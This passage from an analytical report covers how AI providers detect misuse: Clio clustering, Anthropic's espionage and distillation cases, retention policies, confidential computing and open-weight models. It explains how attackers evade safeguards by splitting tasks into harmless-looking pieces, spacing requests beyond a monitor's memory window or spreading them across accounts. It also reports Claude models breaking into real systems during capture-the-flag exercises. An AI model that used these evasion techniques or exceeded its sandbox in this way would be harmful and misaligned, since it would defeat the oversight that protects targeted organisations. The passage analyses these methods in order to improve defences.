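3. Another model reads 50 summaries from a cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and description that distinguish the two.
4. The model groups related clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down to thousands.
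5. Analysts browse the result as a map, which they can colour by language, growth or how often Claude refused.

The researchers estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. They did not publish the number of clusters, because coordinated abusers could use it to work out how much traffic they could send without forming a cluster of their own.

When used for general research on how people use Claude, Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The summaries and cluster descriptions both omit private details. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. Finally, a model reads the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

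Tamkin and colleagues used a model to check these layers on 5,000 conversations. It found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The model was right on 98% of a separate set of test examples. These results are good evidence for ordinary use, but they do not cover deliberate attempts to make the system leak. *CLIOPATRA* studies such attempts, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is another stress test of privacy leaks in cluster summaries.

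To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct heading from a list of 20. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. The researchers think the score was lower partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic harmful examples. Reviewers checked 200 summaries of real conversations, half of them already flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

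Clio's privacy figures do not apply when Anthropic uses it to investigate abuse. In these investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid if the aim is to ban someone, but it means Clio is privacy-preserving in only one of its two uses.

Three cases show what the method adds:

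- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke a rule, but together they came from a network of automated accounts producing spam.
- Many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexual role-play.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Anthropic removed the accounts after staff investigated them. It does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, since an innocent user can easily be grouped with abusers.

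Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its other detectors. Analysts looked for clusters of conversations that a model rated as worrying but the classifiers had not flagged, or the reverse. The classifiers had been flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed sexual content when the user asked for a translation. In October 2024, when Claude first became able to operate a computer, Anthropic used Clio to look for kinds of misuse its testers had not anticipated.

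Clio can't find a single extreme case, because one conversation does not form a cluster. It also leaves out customers with zero data retention. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 similarly groups requests by meaning across accounts, but it can block a request as it arrives, whereas Clio summarizes a sample of past conversations for analysts.

### Four cases from Anthropic's reports

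Providers sometimes publish reports on misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's are among the most detailed, but they vary widely in how much they reveal about detection.

| Case | What Anthropic found | When | Signal it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | Criminals using Claude in cyber extortion | Earlier in 2025 | Internal monitoring |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | An attack on about 30 organisations, with a handful of successful intrusions | Mid-September 2025 | "Suspicious activity" |
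| Distillation, reported February 2026 | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | At least one campaign while it was still running | Request metadata, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical infrastructure |
| Espionage, reported September 2026 | An operation against roughly 50 organisations | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | None |

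The extortion case was one of five main cases in an Anthropic report dated August 27, 2025. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) describes misuse involving coding, data analysis and writing, and attributes its discovery to internal monitoring systems without giving further detail. The discovery could have come from a classifier, unusual account activity or an investigator's hunch.

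The November case is the decomposition attack carried out with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September and says the company recognised it as espionage only after investigating, so the initial alarm was probably about unusual activity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The company suspended the accounts and added classifiers for similar behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

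The February reports on distillation are much more informative about detection signals. One campaign used more than 13 million exchanges to try to copy Claude's skill at programming and using tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes it to the Chinese company MiniMax from request metadata and technical infrastructure. The campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could observe this because it had found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

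Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts and produced over 3.4 million exchanges. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. In another campaign, accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that software was spreading work evenly among them (load balancing). Khilar adds that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

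The distillation continued despite Anthropic's bans. The company's September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, with Alibaba's accounting for over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Moonshot was by then forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. The content of those requests would have looked ordinary because real customers had written it. Anthropic says it uses metadata and irregular activity to find the accounts behind such proxies, then looks for the organisation that runs them instead of banning accounts one at a time.

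The operation against roughly 50 organisations involved Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom Anthropic identified as university students. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and the operators saved target lists and stolen passwords so that later sessions could resume the work. They took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic describes the attackers' methods at length but does not explain what first drew its attention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* uses the case to illustrate why a provider needs to look across requests. That inference is fair given how the agents worked, but the case isn't evidence that such a check detected the operation.

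### How other operations came to light

Some of the clearest signals in the September report came from activity outside Claude. On September 11, 2025, a network of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced about 70 sites to one account. The prompts alone might have looked like an ordinary publisher's, because people often use language models to rewrite news articles.

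Tips from outsiders led to two of the nine influence operations in the report. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner reported Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic. OpenAI, which had noticed banned users returning to its own service, gave the other tip. It led Anthropic to an account producing batches of 50 political posts for Kenya. A person banned by one provider can move to another, and neither provider can see the move unless they share information.

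OpenAI succeeded in that case, but it found the Tumbler Ridge killer's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. A provider has repeated chances to recognise an operation that keeps posting on the same subject, while it may have very few chances to recognise one person with a new account.

Google has also reported a distillation campaign, which Khilar puts at more than 100,000 prompts. That is far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but the difference does not show that people copy Google's models less, because the companies may count differently, combine accounts differently, or choose different cases to publish.

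### Why the cases give no detection rate

These cases show that providers can sometimes find coordinated misuse, even across thousands of accounts. They don't show how often, because that would require knowing how many operations the providers missed. The reports also describe only some of the operations the providers found.

The selection is also unrepresentative. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Anthropic's *Attack navigator* covers a larger set, 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it too includes only accounts that the company's automated safeguards and investigators found. In distillation cases, Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and much of the evidence is in records that only Anthropic holds.

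Detection may come late. One attacker in the September report used a stolen key for about three weeks, and the hacktivist used stolen keys for a month. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models. Anthropic also acknowledges that in one case of Chinese state surveillance, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

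More recent figures look better. Khilar cites Anthropic's October 2026 statement that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts in less than two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. But the two-hour figure covers only accounts that Anthropic banned, so it leaves out any campaign that Anthropic never found.

A provider could estimate what it misses by paying a team to run realistic campaigns against it in secret and counting how many it catches. It could also check tips from outsiders against its own records. If 50 tips arrived and the provider had already flagged the accounts in 30 of them, its detection rate for that kind of operation would be about 60%. Two published tips are far too few for this estimate, and outsiders mostly notice operations that post in public. An attacker who uses a model to break into a company and then keeps quiet would rarely appear in the sample.

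## Who keeps the records and who may read them

A monitor that looks for patterns across weeks needs data from earlier weeks for comparison. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on what data a provider must keep for this purpose and whose machines should store it.

### The argument for keeping customers' text

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the company's reasons for storing the prompts and outputs of its most capable models. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

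1. Some serious misuse is visible only across several requests.
2. Finding it means comparing requests over time.
3. The comparison needs the text of the earlier prompts and outputs.
4. So the provider must store that text.

The first step is well supported, since agents that refuse a harmful task often complete it when it is split into pieces. But the kinds of misuse that Anthropic cites differ in how much history a monitor needs to detect them.

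| Misuse | What a monitor would need to remember | Could it manage without the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N jailbreaking (hundreds of slight variations of one prompt) | How many similar or nearly flagged prompts an account has sent | Mostly, with a count of high scores |
| A stolen key | The account's usual hours, addresses, models and volume | Often |
| An espionage campaign split into ordinary-looking tasks | What the tasks were and how they fit together | Only in part |

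Anthropic's second step is hard to dispute. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. It is less clear how long it must keep that information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't claim that detection requires 30 days specifically.

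Giving the monitor a longer memory mainly slows an attacker down. Suppose an attack takes 17 messages and the attacker wants no more than four of them in the monitor's memory at once. Sending them all from one account takes 28 days if the memory lasts seven days, and 120 days if it lasts 30. Neither length helps against an attacker who spreads the messages over accounts that the provider can't link.

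The third step is the weakest of the three premises. A provider could delete each message and keep only a score for it. If the messages are independent, this loses nothing. Let rᵢ be how many times likelier an attacker is than an ordinary user to send message i. Then

log(odds after n messages) = log(starting odds) + log(r₁) + log(r₂) + … + log(rₙ)

and the provider can hold the whole history of an account as one running total.

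The total fails when the evidence lies in the combination of questions. Suppose 1% of ordinary users ask how old wiring fails and, independently, 1% ask how insurers investigate fires. Among arsonists each question is just as common, but half of those who ask one also ask the other. Each question alone then has r = 1 and adds log(1) = 0 to the total. Yet one arsonist in 200 asks both, compared with one ordinary user in 10,000, so the pair should multiply the odds by 50. A monitor that kept only the scores would have lost this evidence.

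Embeddings and short summaries hold more information than scores but less than the full text. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built uses embeddings to group related requests across accounts, so it might connect the two questions. But a reader could still learn what the customer wanted from a summary such as "asks how insurers investigate fires", and software can sometimes reconstruct much of a text from its embedding. A company that promised to keep no content but kept embeddings or summaries would be interpreting that promise too loosely.

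If a provider discovers a new kind of attack in November, it can't run a detector for it on October's traffic if it kept only the scores. Nor can anyone check whether an old score was right without the text. Metadata and scores can therefore replace the text for detecting many known patterns, but not for detecting a pattern nobody anticipated or reviewing a decision that somebody later contests.

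Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the customer could store the text instead of the provider, as long as the monitoring software can read it there. By the end of the year, both companies offered something of this kind. Provider storage is still better for comparing activity across customers. With customer storage, an attacker who uses stolen keys from five companies leaves a piece of the work in each of five separate stores, and connecting the pieces requires letting one monitor read all five or sharing a signal between them.

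### What providers keep by default

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers who want less retention have to apply, and OpenAI approves them individually. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs go | Who at OpenAI may read them |
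|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | Authorised reviewers |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Left out of the abuse logs; features such as saved responses can still store them | Nobody, as far as the abuse logs are concerned |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Left out of the abuse logs; OpenAI also ignores requests to save a response | Nobody |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | Nobody, unless the customer shares them |
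| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag | Reviewers, for the flagged exchanges |

OpenAI can impose the arrangements in the last two rows. It reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. It can impose Safety Retention only when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. So OpenAI also regards readable text as necessary in some cases, even though it has presented itself as the company that doesn't demand it.

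ZDR has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and if the classifier detects a possible case, the company keeps the image for a person to review, regardless of the customer's settings. American law requires the company to report apparent cases. Some features need storage, so OpenAI lists its services for uploaded files, batches of requests, fine-tuning and hosted agents as ineligible for ZDR. OpenAI may also store the model's encrypted intermediate results on its machines for up to 24 hours to avoid reprocessing a long prompt.

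"Authorised reviewers" can include people who don't work for the provider. OpenAI lists outside contractors that help it review flagged content, and says these contractors keep samples only during the review.

Anthropic offers ZDR on its older models to customers who qualify, but it keeps text from its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, for at least 30 days. OpenAI's default retention period, by contrast, is normally a maximum. As of November 9, the Covered Models were Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the three corresponding versions of Mythos, which only approved partners can use. After the 30 days, Anthropic deletes the text automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

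### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, now had to switch on retention to use the new models. Nothing changed for people with personal accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

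By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys.

Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes an Anthropic report predicting that the policy would "be unpopular" and a real commercial risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. This is some evidence that Anthropic believed its argument, since a company looking for an excuse to collect data would probably not choose one it expected to drive away banks.

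Many customers accepted the reasoning and still couldn't comply. A bank that lets another company hold sensitive data has to tell its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as legally privileged documents or reports on drug safety. According to Anthropic, these customers did not object to having a person check a flag, but they wanted that person to be one of their own employees.

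OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19. The system is meant to find patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's first two premises almost entirely, including that intentions may become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the preview directly with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI began a phased release on September 22. The system is for business customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that ordinary ChatGPT accounts never had zero data retention.

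Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important, and announced it on September 1. Help Net Security rightly notes that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers, and a small company without a security team might have asked for something quite different. A public beta for eligible customers opened on November 23.

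In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications. This conflicts with its original argument, because for some months it could not run the long comparisons it had called necessary on these customers' traffic. It seems to have judged the risk acceptable for customers it had approved, with its real-time classifiers still running. The restriction to internal use would also have kept out most outsiders. Under these terms, a bank's staff could have used Fable to review contracts, but the bank's public card assistant probably would not have qualified.

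### How the two systems work

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that advises companies on AI, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. Combined with OpenAI's own description, the process for a bank with ZDR is roughly this:

1. The model answers a request, and automated checks examine the exchange.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule happens to select it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and answer.
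3. The software writes them to the bank's own Amazon or Microsoft storage with a 30-day expiry date. The bank must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
5. Automated systems examine related exchanges together for signs of misuse.
6. If they find any, the bank receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity.

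EFS starts with a larger store of records. Metz reports that customers must still retain prompts and responses from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, though they can now do so in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans these records and creates a report called a Safety Case when it finds a worrying pattern. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the report contains harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team looks up those transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

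| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Text stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and outputs of the covered models |
| Location | Customer's Amazon S3 or Azure storage | Customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud storage; support for Microsoft Foundry to follow |
| Time kept | 30 days | 30 days |
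| Encryption keys | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record | The customer holds the keys |
| Who runs the scan | OpenAI's automated systems | The cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and on Google's own service; otherwise Anthropic |
| Frequency of scans | Each exchange as it happens; OpenAI's announcement gives no schedule for the comparisons | "Occasional 15-minute scans" |
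| What the provider learns | Category and severity | That there is an alert, plus monitoring metadata |
| Who reviews the text | The customer, who may share it in an appeal | The customer, who reports the result |

The first row shows the most important difference for detection. If someone splits an attack into six pieces that each look harmless, OpenAI's classifier may refer none of them. If the sampling rule stores one exchange in ten (an invented rate), the chance that it stores at least two of the six, the minimum needed for a comparison, is about 11%. A classifier with a low threshold for referral would do better, because many pieces look slightly suspicious. EFS would have all six for 30 days, but the bank would hold far more sensitive text as a result, although OpenAI's method also leaves it with a new collection of records to protect.

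Metz attributes the phrase about 15-minute scans to Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models. The phrase could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes, that one runs every 15 minutes, or that each covers 15 minutes of traffic. A scan that covers only 15 minutes of traffic would be of little use against an attack that takes a week. Anthropic's September announcement mentions a "rolling window" without giving its length. The company may have withheld the length because an attacker could use it to decide how far apart to space requests. Anthropic also promises monitoring across accounts, but does not say whether one scan can compare accounts that belong to different customers.

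Customer-held keys give less protection against the provider's software than the name suggests. In OpenAI's general scheme, the key never leaves the customer's cloud account, but the customer grants OpenAI a limited role that lets it encrypt and decrypt through the cloud's key service. Automated monitoring requires some permission of this kind. The customer can see in its own logs when somebody used the key, and can withdraw the role, after which OpenAI cannot read the stored records.

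If the bank in the earlier examples moved its assistant to Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock, EFS would remove the human review by AWS that otherwise comes with the model. AWS would run the scan, and the data would stay within AWS. According to Help Net Security, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

In August, Gogia said the dispute was about where the evidence should be kept. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case file and the provider to keep the alert. By November, Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's arrangement for customers who qualify, keeping the 30-day rule but giving up its own access to the text.

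### Trusting the scanner, the customer and the alert

Privacy-minded customers can object that they still have to trust the scanning software. It reads everything in the store, and a change to its code could make it send out more than a category. Even the category reveals something, since an alert marked "biological" from a drug company might hint at an unannounced project. Gogia thinks that the design is entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for decades, and that the hard part is checking that it works as described. It helps a little if the cloud company runs the software, because a bank that already keeps its data with AWS then doesn't have to trust another organisation with the text. The bank can also inspect the access logs, which show that the software opened a record but not how it classified it.

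People worried about misuse object that the customer may be the abuser, and that a criminal company is unlikely to report itself. Both designs partly address this because the provider also receives a signal, which OpenAI says it will use to decide whether enforcement is necessary. A customer who deleted an incriminating record early would leave an entry in OpenAI's index with no matching record, which would look suspicious. Both companies also restrict these arrangements to approved customers, and a fraudster with a prepaid card is unlikely to be approved.

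The more realistic danger is a dishonest employee or a thief using an honest company's key. The company then wants to know who was responsible, and its staff are well placed to find out. Anthropic has seen misuse with credentials stolen from business customers and cites this as one reason for monitoring over time. Relying on the company to investigate fails if the dishonest employee works on the security team that receives the alerts.

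I find no equally good answer to the loss of the text for correcting errors.

Most alerts about rare misuse are false, so somebody has to read the flagged text, and the customer now has to do it. When OpenAI previewed its system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had explained little about how it would handle false positives. A wrongly accused customer can investigate using its own records and appeal by sharing the relevant text with OpenAI, if it is willing to disclose that text. A law firm whose flagged prompts contain a client's secrets may have to either reveal them or accept a penalty.

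In many cases the customer's staff will judge alerts better than the provider's. A bank's staff would know, for example, that a burst of hacking questions came from a security exercise the bank had ordered. But detector errors are harder to see from inside one company. Suppose a faulty update to a detector produces 1,000 false alerts in a month, spread evenly over 500 customers. Each customer sees two, which look like chance errors. A reviewer at the provider who could read every customer's alerts would probably recognise the fault on the first day. The reports that EFS customers send back could also reveal such faults if they are frequent and honest, though a customer has a reason to call an embarrassing incident a false alarm.

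The division of labour also adds wage costs. Help Net Security tells security managers at regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue. Gogia makes a similar point about OpenAI's system, which he thinks shifts the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing is an attempt to replace some of this trust with hardware. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an administrator of the machine could read it then. A processor built for confidential computing encrypts a region of memory and blocks access to it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who run the machine.

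A customer at the other end of a network connection can't see whether such a region exists or what is running in it. Remote attestation is the procedure for finding out. In simplified form:

1. The processor loads a program into the sealed region and computes a hash of it.
2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one secret. The secret key never leaves the region.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, the public key and a random number that the customer has just sent. It signs with a key that depends on a secret its manufacturer built into the chip.
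4. The customer's software checks the signature, checks that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with that of a version it has approved.
5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only the program in the sealed region can read it.

The random number prevents a dishonest operator from replaying an old statement. The hash identifies the running program but doesn't show whether it is harmless. The attestation would succeed even if the approved version copied every prompt to a log. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to examine the code, and again after each update, because any change to the program changes the hash.

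A safety monitor can run in a sealed region too. The classifier would read the prompts there, and the program would release only a category and a severity. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that this can give stronger guarantees than a written policy and still support strict safeguards. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Sealing the monitor makes it much easier to trust what leaves the region, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to read the text to judge whether a user is writing a novel or planning a kidnapping.

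OpenAI is now testing the idea on the model itself. Under ZDR, its machines still handle readable text while they process a request. According to Metz, Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even then. Sam Altman announced a closed test on November 25, and only a small group of companies has access. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) compares the approach to Apple's handling of Siri requests sent to the cloud. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers, the price or a launch date, so outsiders can't yet judge how much the system hides. The project's leader said the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand.

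Smaller companies already sell something similar with open-weight models. NEAR AI's service, described in *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users* (Jones, 2025), encrypts a prompt on the user's device and decrypts it only inside secure hardware from Nvidia or Intel. Users don't have to trust the company that runs the model, but they must trust that the chips work as advertised.

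### When a court overrides a deletion promise

Contracts and privacy policies usually make an exception for legal requirements, and that exception can be large, as a lawsuit against OpenAI showed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence, such as users getting ChatGPT to reproduce their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, until the court decided differently.

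The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them, in a separate store with restricted access. The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface without ZDR. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers with ZDR. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June.

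OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had saved under the order and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute in the same case, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

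ZDR protected customers in this case because the order concerned logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted later, and OpenAI had no such logs for these customers. The systems of 2026 change this slightly, because a bank that uses EFS or Private Safety Processing has up to 30 days of prompts and outputs in its own storage. If someone sues the bank, a court could order it to stop the automatic deletion and hand over the records. The bank holds the keys, so it could not claim that it was unable to read them.

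## What prompt and output records cannot show

A court that obtains every prompt and output a company has stored may still not learn what it wants to know. Some traffic goes through machines whose owners keep no records. Some recorded text fits an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. Records also don't show what happened outside the endpoint, such as what a person did with an answer. Keeping records longer can add context that clarifies ambiguous text, but it can't fill the other two gaps.

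### Models that run outside a provider's view

Suppose a thief downloads a model with public weights, runs it on a private machine and has it look for weaknesses in a bank's website. The model's maker receives no prompts, and nobody else can read them later unless the thief keeps a log. The bank's web server records the requests it receives, so the bank may notice an attack, but it can't see what the thief asked for or which model was used.

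Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use software that directs agents to find and exploit weaknesses in an organisation's internet-connected systems. Whitehouse reproduces the main passage of the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026). According to the NCSC, the weaknesses and the agents' tools are familiar, but attackers can now work more quickly, cheaply and persistently by combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

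Prompts that come through a reseller at least reach a provider, although under somebody else's account.

Open models are only slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, measured a similar gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

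If these estimates hold, a provider that keeps attackers away from its best model delays their access to similar abilities by about half a year. Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses, but open models can already cause harm. Epoch AI also reports that one of them, GLM 5.3, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

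Training an open model to refuse such work would help only until somebody removed that training, and some developers have done little of it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Once people have downloaded the weights, no laboratory can enforce a safeguard. Companies that host open models are a partial exception, because their customers' prompts pass through an endpoint they could monitor.

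The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers for that reason. Anthropic's misuse reports therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

Splitting work among several providers causes a milder version of the same problem. Each provider may keep perfect records of its own share and still lack the rest. Suppose a job has six parts and each part goes to one of three providers at random. The chance that all six go to the same provider is 3 × (1/3)⁶, or about 0.4%. The providers could pool their records, but they would first need a way to recognise the same person under three accounts.

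The organisation under attack may have better evidence than any model provider. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises the NCSC's advice, which includes comprehensive logging and planting fake credentials where no legitimate user would go. The organisation can detect an agent that tries one of these credentials, whether the agent runs on Claude or on a model hosted on private hardware.

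The same article reports that the company Infrawatch found 10,848 internet services on 8,105 machines running this sort of attack software. The programs began as tools for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Some of the machines presumably belong to testers, so the figure is not a count of criminals.

### The same question from a defender and an attacker

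A penetration tester working for a bank and a thief who found the bank's code on a badly protected server could both send an endpoint the same prompt: "Here is the code for a login page. Could someone get in without a password, and how would I prove it?" The most useful answer is also the same for both, so records of the prompt and output would not distinguish the tester from the thief.

A provider can't distinguish an attacker from a legitimate user who asks the same question by reading the text more carefully. If one in 50 of the people who ask the question is an attacker, the probability that any one of them is an attacker remains 2% after the provider reads the prompt, however good its classifier is.

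An identity check adds evidence that is not in the text. Suppose 1,000 people ask the question, 20 of them attackers and the rest defenders. The provider asks each person to prove that they work for a known security company. Suppose 80% of the defenders succeed, as do 5% of the attackers, who use forged papers or a stolen account.

| | Defenders | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
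| Everyone who asks | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Pass the check | 784 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fail the check | 196 | 19 | 9% |

The provider can now worry much less about answering people who pass. But nine in ten of those who fail are still harmless, and they are likely to be students, hobbyists and small firms. If the provider refuses everyone who fails, it withholds help from the defenders with the fewest other resources.

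Some providers offer trusted access, in which vetted organisations get a more capable model or looser safeguards. ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a cyber security partnership programme that uses Anthropic's Mythos model, and names BT as the first British company to announce that it had joined. Such a programme gives the provider a legal name, a contract and someone to call when an alert arrives, but it doesn't show what a particular employee intends or whether a thief has taken over the account.

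Knowing who sent a request is less useful than knowing whose system they want to test. A provider could require testers to prove they control the target, for example by placing a code on the website, much as issuers of web encryption certificates do. A bank could then have its own login page tested, but a verified security firm could not use the same access to test a stranger's.

The target of a model's actions matters as well as the user's identity. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The user in each case was Anthropic, running an authorised exercise, and would have passed any identity check.

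Classifiers that read the text could not distinguish the exercises from the intrusions either. When Anthropic ran the hacking classifiers from its public models over three of the records, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When they scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the models reached the internet. The classifiers would have prevented the intrusions, but only by stopping the legitimate exercises too.

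A different check, from the coding agent Claude Code, is instructed to let intended hacking exercises proceed. It would have blocked only 7% of an internal research model's actions, possibly because the run so closely resembled an ordinary exercise. In that incident, whether a given kind of command was permitted or an intrusion depended on who owned the machine.

### What a filter on text cannot guarantee

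Better classifiers might find clues that current ones miss, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that some limits would remain however good the classifiers became. They use "censorship" for any method that lets a text through if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it, for instance with a refusal. Most current filters are semantic, which means they classify a text by its meaning, while syntactic filters only check for fixed patterns, such as words on a list.

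Their argument about computer programs is the most abstract:

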